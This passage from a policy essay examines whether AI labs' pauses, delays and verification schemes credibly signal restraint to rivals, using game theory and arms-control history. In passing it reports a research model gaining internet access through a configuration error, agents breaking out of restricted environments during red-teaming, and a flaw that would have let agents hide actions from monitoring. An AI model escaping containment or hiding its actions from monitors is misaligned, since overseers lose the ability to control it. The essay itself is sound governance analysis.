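In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, including Elon Musk and Emad Mostaque, who ran Stability AI.

Musk had registered a new AI company, xAI, in Nevada about two weeks before the letter appeared. He announced it in July and released its first chatbot, Grok, in November. Stability AI released a family of language models within a month of the letter. Many people concluded that Musk had wanted his competitors to stop while he caught up.

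The facts fit that account, but they also fit a more charitable one. The letter asked for a pause that included all the key developers, and none of them paused. In an assurance game, a sincere developer races when it expects the others to race. Musk later said he had expected the letter to be futile and had signed it to put his view on record. Grok also didn't break the letter's terms, since xAI's own tests placed the first version below GPT-4.

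A rival could learn little from Musk's signature because he gave up nothing by signing. The proposed limit was far above anything xAI could have trained in those six months, so it would have stopped OpenAI but not xAI. Even OpenAI might not have lost much, since Sam Altman said that April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. An insincere competitor would have signed as readily as a sincere one, so the letter belongs in the top row of the table.

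Most of the academics who signed, by contrast, had no competing product. Their signatures gave the public some evidence of how worried researchers were, but none about what any company would do.

### OpenAI's September pause

On 20 September 2026, a research model at OpenAI exploited a configuration error and gained some access to the internet. The company responded by halting the training of its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, 11 days later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The pause also covered internal use of these models. Unlike the signatories of 2023, OpenAI was giving up work it was already doing.

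OpenAI later wrote that the pause came "at a real competitive cost", but gave no figure. If the company had a three-month lead over its nearest rival, 11 days would be about 12 per cent of it. The pause may have hurt OpenAI less than this suggests, because the company was short of compute at the time. In *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, Siddiqui (2026) reported on 11 September that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan to preserve capacity for existing ones. Any chips that the pause freed for paying customers would have made up for some of the lost progress.

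Rivals could not watch the pause, and OpenAI did not announce that training had resumed until 23 October, more than three weeks after it did. But they could see some of the work done in the meantime. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and the agents found a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites use. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the Brotli project has since published a record of the flaw and released corrected versions. This is evidence that the security work was real, though it cannot show that all training had stopped.

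Outside evaluators could confirm less about OpenAI's repairs. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system during a review earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

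An insincere company would probably have paused as well. A company whose model has just reached the internet without permission has its own reasons to stop, including the risk of lawsuits and of a worse incident soon after. In August, OpenAI had already halted training of its latest models for two weeks and postponed its largest planned training run. ARY News' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026) adds that OpenAI's own rules required stronger safeguards before work on its next major model could continue.

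Suppose a rival is 50 per cent confident that OpenAI is sincere, and thinks that a sincere company would have paused in these circumstances with a probability of 80 per cent and an insincere one with a probability of 70 per cent. The pause should then raise the rival's confidence to only 53 per cent. It is better evidence that OpenAI takes its own accidents seriously than that it would slow down for the sake of an agreement.

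One of the August measures would keep using computing power after training resumes. OpenAI was developing a system to examine its models' reasoning and alert staff to suspicious behaviour within 30 minutes, and ARY News reports that this monitoring would need 20 per cent more computing power. A company that actually runs such a system for years gives up far more than one that stops training for 11 days.

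Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported in September that Anthropic had also stopped training unreleased models for several weeks over the summer, after two incidents that became public in late July. Rivals learned of this pause only afterwards, too late to match it. This is why Osgood wanted each side to announce its steps in advance.

### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day rule

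Anthropic's next move came closer to Osgood's scheme. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced the six-week delay to pretraining and the 14-day wait. Rivals heard about the delay while it was still going on. Amodei added that the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its safety work by January.

He also said that no incident had prompted the decision. If so, the delay is more informative than OpenAI's pause, because a company with nothing to repair has less reason to stop. Rivals had some grounds to doubt him. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) describes rumours from that weekend that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to break encryption. Anthropic had not confirmed them, and some experts thought the claims were overblown.

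Anthropic loses some time by delaying, and it is also committing staff to safety. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment and security, and was now moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders from the teams that build its models. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had also built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. However, some of this work benefits Anthropic whatever its rivals do. Better security makes its models harder to steal, which even a company determined to win the race would want.

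Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 per cent higher on the day of the announcement, at $106.45, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The previous week they had fallen below their initial public offering price of $83. The rise is weak evidence that the delay cost the company nothing, because, as Tech Trenches points out, the index provider MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes at the close of trading, which forced index funds to buy. Still, it suggests that a company interested only in its share price could have made the same announcement.

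Amodei's "Race to the Top", which describes how restraint spreads, raises a similar difficulty. In this account, responsible practices attract talented recruits, who tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. Those companies then copy the practices to compete for staff. If this works, the recruits make up for some of what a company gives up through restraint, so more companies will adopt it. But restraint also becomes weaker evidence of sincerity, because a company that only wanted the recruits would do the same.

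#### Who could see it

Outsiders never saw the original schedule, so an insincere company could have announced the same delay and carried on as planned without giving anything up.

There is some evidence that the delay is real. Tech Trenches found that Anthropic had already mentioned it on 26 October, in the document it filed before selling shares to the public. Anthropic wrote that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new base model "for more than a month" to protect the model from theft. A false statement in such a document carries legal risk, so even Tech Trenches, a critic, believes that Anthropic postponed something. The threat of a penalty can deter a company from making false claims. Now that Anthropic is listed, its shareholders could also sue over false statements that affected the share price.

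The legal risk adds less credibility to the 14-day rule, which depends on details that only the company knows. Tech Trenches objects that the essay does not say anyone will check the wait, record which projects used the new model, or publish that record. Amodei suggests an outside evaluator could judge which research is safety work and which is capabilities work. An insincere company would also have to hide a broken promise from many of its own researchers, some of whom might resign and speak publicly, as Jacob Coxon did when he left Anthropic over its approach to safety. That makes cheating riskier, although a rival could hardly rely on it.

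Another of Anthropic's measures is easier for outsiders to observe. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the company has paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the classifiers that detect misuse. Customers and competitors would notice at once if it broke this promise, but they can learn little from a delayed release about how fast the company is advancing internally.

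#### The timing

Anthropic published the essay 11 days after its shares began trading. Tech Trenches argues that the company's warnings this year have repeatedly coincided with product launches or fundraising. According to The Next Web, on June 1 Anthropic filed confidentially for its stock-market listing, on June 5 it published a paper calling for a coordinated slowdown, and on June 9 it released a new model. Tech Trenches concedes it cannot prove that anyone planned the timing.

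The pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because Anthropic released models on 22 September and 9 November and listed its shares on 19 November, so almost anything it published that autumn would have appeared near a launch or a financial event. The October filing also counts against the suspicion, because Anthropic used it to disclose the delay as a risk before the listing, when the news was more likely to put investors off than to attract them.

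But the complaint is right that a company can benefit from appearing cautious. When it does, rivals learn less from its caution about how it would act if caution hurt it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, observes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that sets it back in the near term, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has no real choice. Only the first kind of case gives rivals much evidence of what Anthropic would do when caution is against its interests.

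#### Whether 14 days is enough

The mathematician Olle Häggström calls the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that there are six more generations of models between the start of full recursive self-improvement and the point at which Anthropic can no longer stop its AI, so the waits would total 84 days. He considers this estimate generous because it assumes that no progress happens during the waits.

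Gould and Bostock (2026) obtained a smaller figure in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, using a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project. In their calculation, a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days, and the 60-day wait that Amodei wants the law to require delays it by 126. The effect is small because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly less capable. Both estimates depend on uncertain assumptions about how AI will speed up research, but under either one, safety researchers gain little extra time.

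Amodei calls the 14-day wait a small first step and an experiment. He does not claim it is enough, and he proposes a longer wait for all frontier developers. He also argues that six weeks is a substantial delay in such a close race, and that Anthropic has given up revenue or large parts of its lead many times before. Häggström thinks this misses the point, because a company on course to destroy the world should delay that outcome whatever its competitors do.

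Häggström asks how much safer the rule makes the world, while a competitor also wants to know what it reveals about Anthropic. A step too small to reduce the danger can still be a reasonable first move if larger steps follow, but a small step is also easy to imitate. Waiting 14 days is a small sacrifice for any company that can keep working with its previous model, and a smaller one if nobody checks. Rivals would learn more about Anthropic if it lengthened the wait or let an outsider confirm that it had waited. They would also learn something if Anthropic quietly ended the experiment.

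On the same day, OpenAI published figures on how its models' perplexity has improved over time, although it called them competitively sensitive. The figures help competitors judge how fast OpenAI is advancing, which a company planning to race ahead in secret would prefer to hide. But they come from OpenAI itself, so their value depends on whether anyone can confirm them.

### Signals between governments

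Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to "signal seriousness to China", and then negotiate a joint slowdown. In Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, he recommends that if the negotiations fail and Beijing seems determined to race, the United States resume development as slowly as it can without losing to China.

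How convincing this signal would be depends on how much of its lead the United States would give up by pausing. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. A slower American industry would give them less to learn from, so they would slow down somewhat too. The article concludes that the United States could slow down without an agreement and probably keep its lead. That makes a pause easier for Washington to accept but less convincing to Beijing, which might think the United States was giving up little.

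The Soviet Union tried this kind of signal in 1985. That July, its new leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced that it would stop all nuclear tests from 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. The halt would last until the end of the year, and longer if the United States joined in. As in Osgood's scheme, Gorbachev announced the step in advance, set a date and invited a response. American seismographs could detect most underground explosions, so outsiders could check the halt far more easily than anyone can check a delayed training run.

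President Ronald Reagan's administration declined to join. American officials said that the Soviet Union had just completed an intensive series of tests, so it would lose little by stopping. They doubted that they could detect small explosions reliably, and noted that the Soviet Union had abruptly ended an earlier moratorium in 1961 with a large series of tests that it must have already prepared. Reagan instead invited Soviet experts to Nevada to measure the force of an American explosion.

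The first objection weakened over time. Gorbachev repeatedly extended the moratorium and kept it for nearly 19 months, while the United States carried out more than 20 tests. An insincere government might well stop testing for five months after finishing a series, but it is much less likely to wait a year and a half while its rival keeps testing. By then, the moratorium belonged somewhat below the top row of the table.

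Washington still didn't join, because it also wanted to test for its own purposes, which no Soviet gesture could change. The administration held that the United States needed tests for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons, both to keep existing warheads reliable and to develop new ones. Some of the research for Reagan's missile defence programme also depended on them. A costly signal can persuade a party that would stop if it trusted its rival, but not one that prefers to continue even when its rival has stopped. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

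The moratorium still had some effect. In 1986, Moscow let American scientists from a private environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, set up seismic stations near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. This weakened the argument that the Soviet Union would never accept monitoring on its own territory. That August, the US House of Representatives voted to restrict American testing if the Soviet Union did the same, but Congress dropped the measure in the autumn. The two governments began talks on testing in 1987, measured explosions at each other's sites in 1988, and in 1990 agreed on ways to verify two older treaties that limited the size of tests. Other changes in their relations also contributed, so it is hard to say how much of this the moratorium caused.

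Kydd argues that Gorbachev won Western trust mainly through larger concessions. Under a treaty signed in December 1987, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, with inspectors from each country watching. A year later, Gorbachev announced that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 troops without asking for anything in return, and in 1989 he let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall. A Soviet leader planning to attack or intimidate Western Europe would have been very unlikely to do these things.

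Gorbachev announced a second halt to nuclear testing in October 1991, and Congress passed a moratorium on US tests the following year. By then the Soviet Union no longer existed, and the United States had much less use for new warheads.

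## How verification changes the answer

A costly signal can persuade a rival that a developer means to keep an agreement, and verification lets the rival check whether the developer is keeping it. Verification makes cheating less profitable and being cheated less dangerous, which are both reasons to accept an agreement. But it also lets outsiders see things that a developer would rather hide from competitors, and some developers will refuse an agreement for that reason alone.

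### How often inspectors must catch a cheat

Take the two equal rivals from the prisoner's dilemma described earlier. Each gets 44 points if both comply and 35 if both race, while a developer that races alone gets 76.7. Now suppose that inspectors may discover a violation before breakout, the point at which the cheat has turned it into a decisive lead. If they do, the agreement ends, the rival starts racing too, and the cheat gets 35. If q is the chance of staying unseen until breakout, cheating is worth

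q × 76.7 + (1 − q) × 35

Complying is better when this is less than 44, so q must be below 9 ÷ 41.7, or about 22 per cent. Complying is therefore still the better choice if inspectors miss one cheat in five.

The longer breakout takes, the more chances inspectors get. If they have the same chance d of finding the violation each month, a cheat who needs six months stays undetected with probability (1 − d)⁶. For that probability to fall below 22 per cent, d has to be about 22.5 per cent. The table gives the required d for other breakout times, and for an agreement whose penalties lower a caught cheat's payoff from 35 points to 20.

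| Breakout time | Monthly detection needed | With a 15-point penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 6% | 3.5% |
| 12 months | 12% | 7% |
| 6 months | 22.5% | 13% |
| 3 months | 40% | 25% |
| 1 month | 78% | 58% |

If AI assistance doubles the speed of research, a six-month breakout shrinks to three months, and inspections that were good enough before are no longer sufficient. A developer caught late would probably also keep some of its head start. If keeping that head start raised its payoff from 35 to 40, inspectors would need to find about 31 per cent of violations each month, even with a six-month breakout.

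False alarms can also undermine an agreement. Suppose that each month inspectors have a 5 per cent chance of wrongly accusing a developer that complies, and that any accusation ends the agreement. Over six months, the chance of a false accusation is 26 per cent, which reduces the value of complying from 44 points to less than 42. Inspectors who report every irregularity will catch more cheats, but they also give honest developers less reason to stay in the agreement.

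A developer that intends to comply also gains from verification. If it signs and its rival cheats undetected, it gets 2.3 points, compared with 35 if it had refused to sign. Without any checks, it should sign only if it is at least 78 per cent confident that the rival will comply. If cheating has only a 22 per cent chance of going undetected, the developer will usually find out in time to race, so it averages 28 points when the rival cheats. It then needs only 44 per cent confidence to sign.

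### What inspectors learn

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that the drawbacks of inspections explain why states so seldom limit their weapons, even though arming less would save both sides a great deal. To trust an agreement, a state must see enough of its rival's forces to know that the rival is complying, but what it sees may also reveal where those forces are weak and how to attack them. A deal therefore needs enough transparency to show compliance without making either side insecure, and often no level of transparency meets both conditions.

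Coe and Vaynman find this problem in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War. They estimate that these cases account for almost 40 per cent of all arming in the past two centuries. In Iraq, United Nations inspectors searched for banned weapons for seven years, and American intelligence agencies used the inspections to learn about Saddam Hussein's security services. In December 1998, the United States and Britain began bombing Iraq within a day of the inspectors' departure, and the security services were among the targets. Although Iraq had already destroyed most of its banned weapons, it still had a reason to obstruct inspectors whose work might be used to find targets.

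Exposure can be added to the payoff model as a loss of e points for each side. A developer loses these points whether it complies or cheats, because the inspectors come either way, so e does not alter the temptation to cheat. But the agreement is now worth only 44 − e, and both sides will refuse it if e is more than 9. Here are three invented inspection regimes:

| Regime | Monthly detection | Loss from exposure | Six-month breakout | Three-month breakout |
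|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 10% | 1 point | Cheating pays | Cheating pays |
| Moderate | 25% | 6 points | Both accept | Cheating pays |
| Intrusive | 45% | 12 points | Both refuse | Both refuse |

The moderate regime works if breakout takes six months, but if it takes three, that regime no longer deters cheating, and the one that would deter it exposes too much. The only difference between the two cases is how fast one party could win, since the parties' intentions are the same in both.

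If an inspector leaks how an AI company trains its models, a competitor could use that information the next day, so the leak can do harm even without leading to an attack. Some verification proposals therefore have a machine examine the secret information and show the inspector only the result. Nuclear scientists have built prototypes of such machines, called "information barriers", which measure a warhead and show only a green or a red light. Both sides must trust the machine, and each will worry that the other has tampered with it.

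### Treaties with and without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans developing, producing and stockpiling germ weapons. It has no inspectors. A state that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States accepted these terms partly because it expected to lose little if others cheated. It had already given up its own biological weapons in 1969, and it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

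Soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Union set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes that looked civilian but secretly worked on biological weapons. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat. Western governments suspected the truth but could not prove it. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had continued.

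Governments then spent more than six years negotiating inspections for the convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch violators and would put American biodefence work and commercial secrets at risk. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the United States thought the proposed inspections were too weak to show compliance but still revealed too much.

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, under which the superpowers destroyed the missiles mentioned in the previous section, let each side send inspectors to the other's sites. They confirmed declared stocks, watched the missiles being destroyed and visited declared sites at short notice. For 13 years, American inspectors also kept watch outside a missile factory in Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors outside one in Magna, Utah.

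Even then, secrecy limited what the two sides would allow. American negotiators had asked for the right to inspect almost any suspicious site. When the Soviet government was more willing than expected, the US government backed away, because its own intelligence agencies and defence companies did not want Soviet inspectors at their sites. The final treaty restricted the factory inspectors largely to shipments big enough to contain a banned missile.

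The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014, the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied, and in 2019 the United States withdrew from the treaty. The sequence fits the idea that inspections deter cheating, but other things differed between the two treaties and between the two periods. Missiles are large, come from a few factories and have no civilian use, whereas a laboratory can use much the same equipment to make a vaccine or a weapon.

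Some parts of AI development are easier to verify than others. Chips are countable and come from a small number of factories. But a research idea that makes training cheaper is easy to hide, and the data centres that train a dangerous model can also serve hospitals and banks.

### Chips, data centres and training runs

Large data centres are the easiest part of AI to verify. They take months to build and draw as much power as a city, and satellites can see their buildings, cooling equipment and electrical substations. Very few companies can make advanced chips, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest patterns on them. An agreement could therefore require a register that tracks each new chip from the factory to its owner, with inspectors to count the chips on site. The main gap would be the chips that companies and governments bought before the register began.

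Counting chips does not show what they are being used for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification meant to reveal this without exposing the models. One uses security features built into the chips, and two use separate devices attached to them, which record network traffic or physical signals such as power use. The other three depend on people, for example through programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers. A cheat would have to evade all six. If each layer had a 5 per cent chance per month of detecting a violation, and the layers were fully independent, together they would have a 26 per cent chance per month, enough to make detection likely if a breakout took six months.

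The Baker study concludes that states could eventually verify compliance with rules on AI work that uses thousands of high-end chips, but engineers have yet to build some of the technology or test it against a determined opponent. The study also calls for safeguards against abuse, since a system that can monitor what every large computer is doing would give great power to whoever runs it.

Random checks could reduce the work of inspection. Suppose a forbidden training run uses 2 per cent of the chips in a declared data centre, and examining a chip always reveals whether it was used in the run. Inspectors who examined 13 randomly chosen chips a month would have a 23 per cent chance of finding at least one that was. If they examined 100, the chance would be 87 per cent. But inspectors can sample only the chips they know about, so a complete register matters more than a large sample.

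Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, are more hopeful about what states could do soon. They judge that states could verify many significant agreements without speculative advances in technology, though some would first need a good deal of research. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, find that many of the ideal technical solutions are not yet feasible, but argue that physical access can often replace them. For example, governments that cannot yet rely on secure monitoring chips could send inspectors into data centres.

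The verification methods that are ready now tend to be the ones that expose the most, because an inspector in the building sees more than a sealed device reports. A government that refuses inspectors today might accept devices in a few years if someone funds their development, but by then breakout may also be faster.

How much inspectors need to see depends on the form of the restraint. Electricity meters and satellite pictures can provide much of the evidence that the largest data centres are switched off, but if the data centres keep running under a limit, inspectors have to find out what the chips are computing. Earlier calculations suggested that a slowdown should be easier to accept than a ban, because the parties can go on competing for the prize. But a ban is easier to accept in one respect, because the parties have to reveal less to inspectors.

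### MIRI's draft treaty

Scher and Thiergart wrote their study at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. In November 2025, MIRI published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, under which the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the size of training runs until developers can proceed safely.

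The draft would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of what outside researchers estimate OpenAI used for GPT-4, a model from 2023. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations could go ahead under monitoring. People could keep using existing models, but owners would have to declare any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips and place it under supervision.

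The low limit on cluster size lengthens breakout time. Sixteen H100s running at 40 per cent of their rated speed would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations. With that long to search, inspectors would deter a cheat in the payoff model even if they had only a 3 per cent chance of detecting it each month. But governments would have to track a very large number of small clusters, many of which have nothing to do with frontier AI.

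Better algorithms would make the limit less effective. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a result that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need 10²⁴ in a little over four years, and sooner if AI speeds up the research. The draft therefore bans not only large training runs but also some research, including work that would make the agreement harder to verify. Satellites cannot detect such research, so inspectors would have to rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence to enforce that ban.

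MIRI believes its proposal would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it now, but concedes that advances in AI could weaken it and that the political will does not exist. MIRI wants the treaty to succeed, so it has reason to overestimate its feasibility. Still, its estimate is consistent with the other two studies, which also find compute the most promising thing to monitor. The case that a ban on research could be verified is much weaker, and the treaty would not last without that ban.

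### Perplexity as a common yardstick

OpenAI's proposal avoids some of this difficulty by limiting the capability of the finished model. A developer that found a more efficient way to train would reach the limit with less compute, but it would still have to stop there. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki suggests that companies track their models' perplexity, the measure of text prediction introduced earlier.

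A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a lower score is better. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, scores about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began producing new results in mathematics. If these scores use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the right token rose from 37 to 40 to 47 per cent across the three models. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, where that probability would be about 50 per cent, but he cannot say which.

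The first limit in his proposal would hold until developers met a specific safety milestone, such as finding a replacement for today's method of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning. Such a limit would suit wary competitors in one respect, because a company can report a score without revealing how it achieved it. The score still reveals how far along the company is, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that no scores from other developers are available.

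Besides perplexity's poor comparability between companies and its failure to capture reasoning, Pachocki names two more limits. Perplexity does not correspond to any task that people care about, so nobody can tell from a score whether a model could, say, attack a power grid. Scores also cannot fall below a certain floor, because text is partly unpredictable, and nobody knows where that floor is. As models approach it, smaller improvements in the score correspond to larger gains in ability, so a series of equally spaced limits on the score would permit larger and larger gains.

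A perplexity limit has a serious gap because it doesn't cover reasoning. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that OpenAI's own figures show little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Nearly all the progress in that period came from later training and from models that reason step by step, so a limit slightly beyond GPT-4's level would hardly have slowed it.

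Comparing scores between companies is also difficult in practice, because developers divide text into tokens differently and train on different data, both of which change the score. OpenAI measured its models on its own internal code, which competitors cannot see. A common test would need material that no developer had trained on, held by a party they all trusted. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* also cites researchers at Google DeepMind, who say that a low score does not prove that a model is accurate.

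Some of these problems have solutions. A METR employee known as Tenobrus, speaking for himself, thought perplexity was a much better basis for pacing than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. But a verification system needs more than a good measure. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI's later statement on limits does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. A competitor would need to know all three before deciding whether to accept.

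### Evaluators inside the companies

A company's internal use of its models is harder to check than their training. From outside the building, chips that serve customers look much like chips that help researchers design the next model. Confirming that a developer has observed a waiting period requires reading its internal records or talking to its staff.

In September, Amodei proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both how it trains models and the finished products. He called this the key step for making any commitment to pacing verifiable, and immediately committed Anthropic to it. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Amodei cited as a precedent the government supervisors who sometimes work inside the banks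 they oversee. However, those supervisors have legal authority, and the banks do not choose them.

#### At Anthropic

By mid-October, six METR employees had company computers, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic withheld customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of its models. It cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing what was redacted.

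Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic is developing three levels of access. At the lowest, an evaluator investigates a narrow question and needs permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, started at that level. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, and a rival would have good reason to agree.

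Before the September promise, METR had begun studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's staff received internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed Anthropic employees. METR could freely state its highest-level conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

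Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in comments quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show others how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. He called this a trade-off. It is much the same one that Coe and Vaynman describe, because the evidence that would best convince a competitor would also help it most to compete.

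Access still gave outsiders information they could not have obtained otherwise. After seeing private data, METR agreed that Anthropic's models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, which METR would not have written if it were only repeating the company's account. The review therefore informed rivals who trust METR, but it gave others little evidence to examine for themselves.

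#### At OpenAI

On 16 November, OpenAI announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to undermine human control (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

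The evaluators will see material such as source code, training data, monitoring systems and intermediate versions of models, depending on what each project needs, according to a list quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objects in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four firms seem able to talk to employees, and that nobody can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on Apollo's approved list contacts Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI answered that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff and that no standards for this kind of work exist yet.

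Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can often approve individual members of the research teams. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the terms it describes come largely from the companies' own announcements. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed, says he watched auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asked colleagues why, given what Altman had already promised. Balesni is also in dispute with OpenAI, though the other two dismissed researchers give similar accounts.

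Some of the terms protect the evaluators. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may also explain publicly how redactions affect its conclusions. It can publish information learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm the information, Apollo can say so.

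For a pacing agreement, what the pilots check matters more than these details. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi observes that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The projects may well show whether a model behaves badly, but they would not show a competitor that OpenAI had stopped a training run, observed a waiting period or stayed below a limit.

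OpenAI may have retreated from employee-like access for innocent reasons. Zvi Mowshowitz suggests that even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to protect, which makes full access expensive and annoying. But a competitor cannot easily tell whether a company is protecting its intellectual property or hiding something discreditable, since it would restrict access in either case.

The amount of material to review is another obstacle. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack, they had six days on site in total. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly less reliable than human researchers. Even an evaluator with on-site access may be unable to read more than a small fraction of what a frontier company's agents do in a week.

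#### Across borders

American evaluators might be enough for an agreement between American companies. METR does not accept payment for its assessments, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, although the companies give it access to their models. A company that distrusted METR's judgement could propose another evaluator, and a federal law could give the job to a public agency.

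Beijing has no such reason to believe an organisation based in Berkeley, and no American company is likely to give Chinese inspectors its source code. Amodei lists verification as a challenge for any agreement with authoritarian governments. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing have set up does not solve this problem, because each government decides what to report. For a limit on training, the most realistic checks between the two countries are those that need the least access to the models, such as satellites, registries of chips and devices that both sides have inspected.

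The leading side would also have more reason to resist inspections, even if both sides had the same right to carry them out. If Chinese developers are six months or more behind, an inspector who learned an American company's methods could save them much of that time, while an American inspector in Hangzhou would probably find less worth copying.

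## Dividing the terms between leader and follower

Even if inspectors can confirm that two developers have both stopped work, the stop can help one and hurt the other. Suppose one developer is six months ahead when both agree to a freeze. If the follower can use the time to learn what the leader already knows, the leader loses some of its advantage. Otherwise, the freeze keeps the follower in second place during months when it might have caught up. Unequal rivals therefore have to bargain over terms that leave both better off than a race would.

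### The bargaining range

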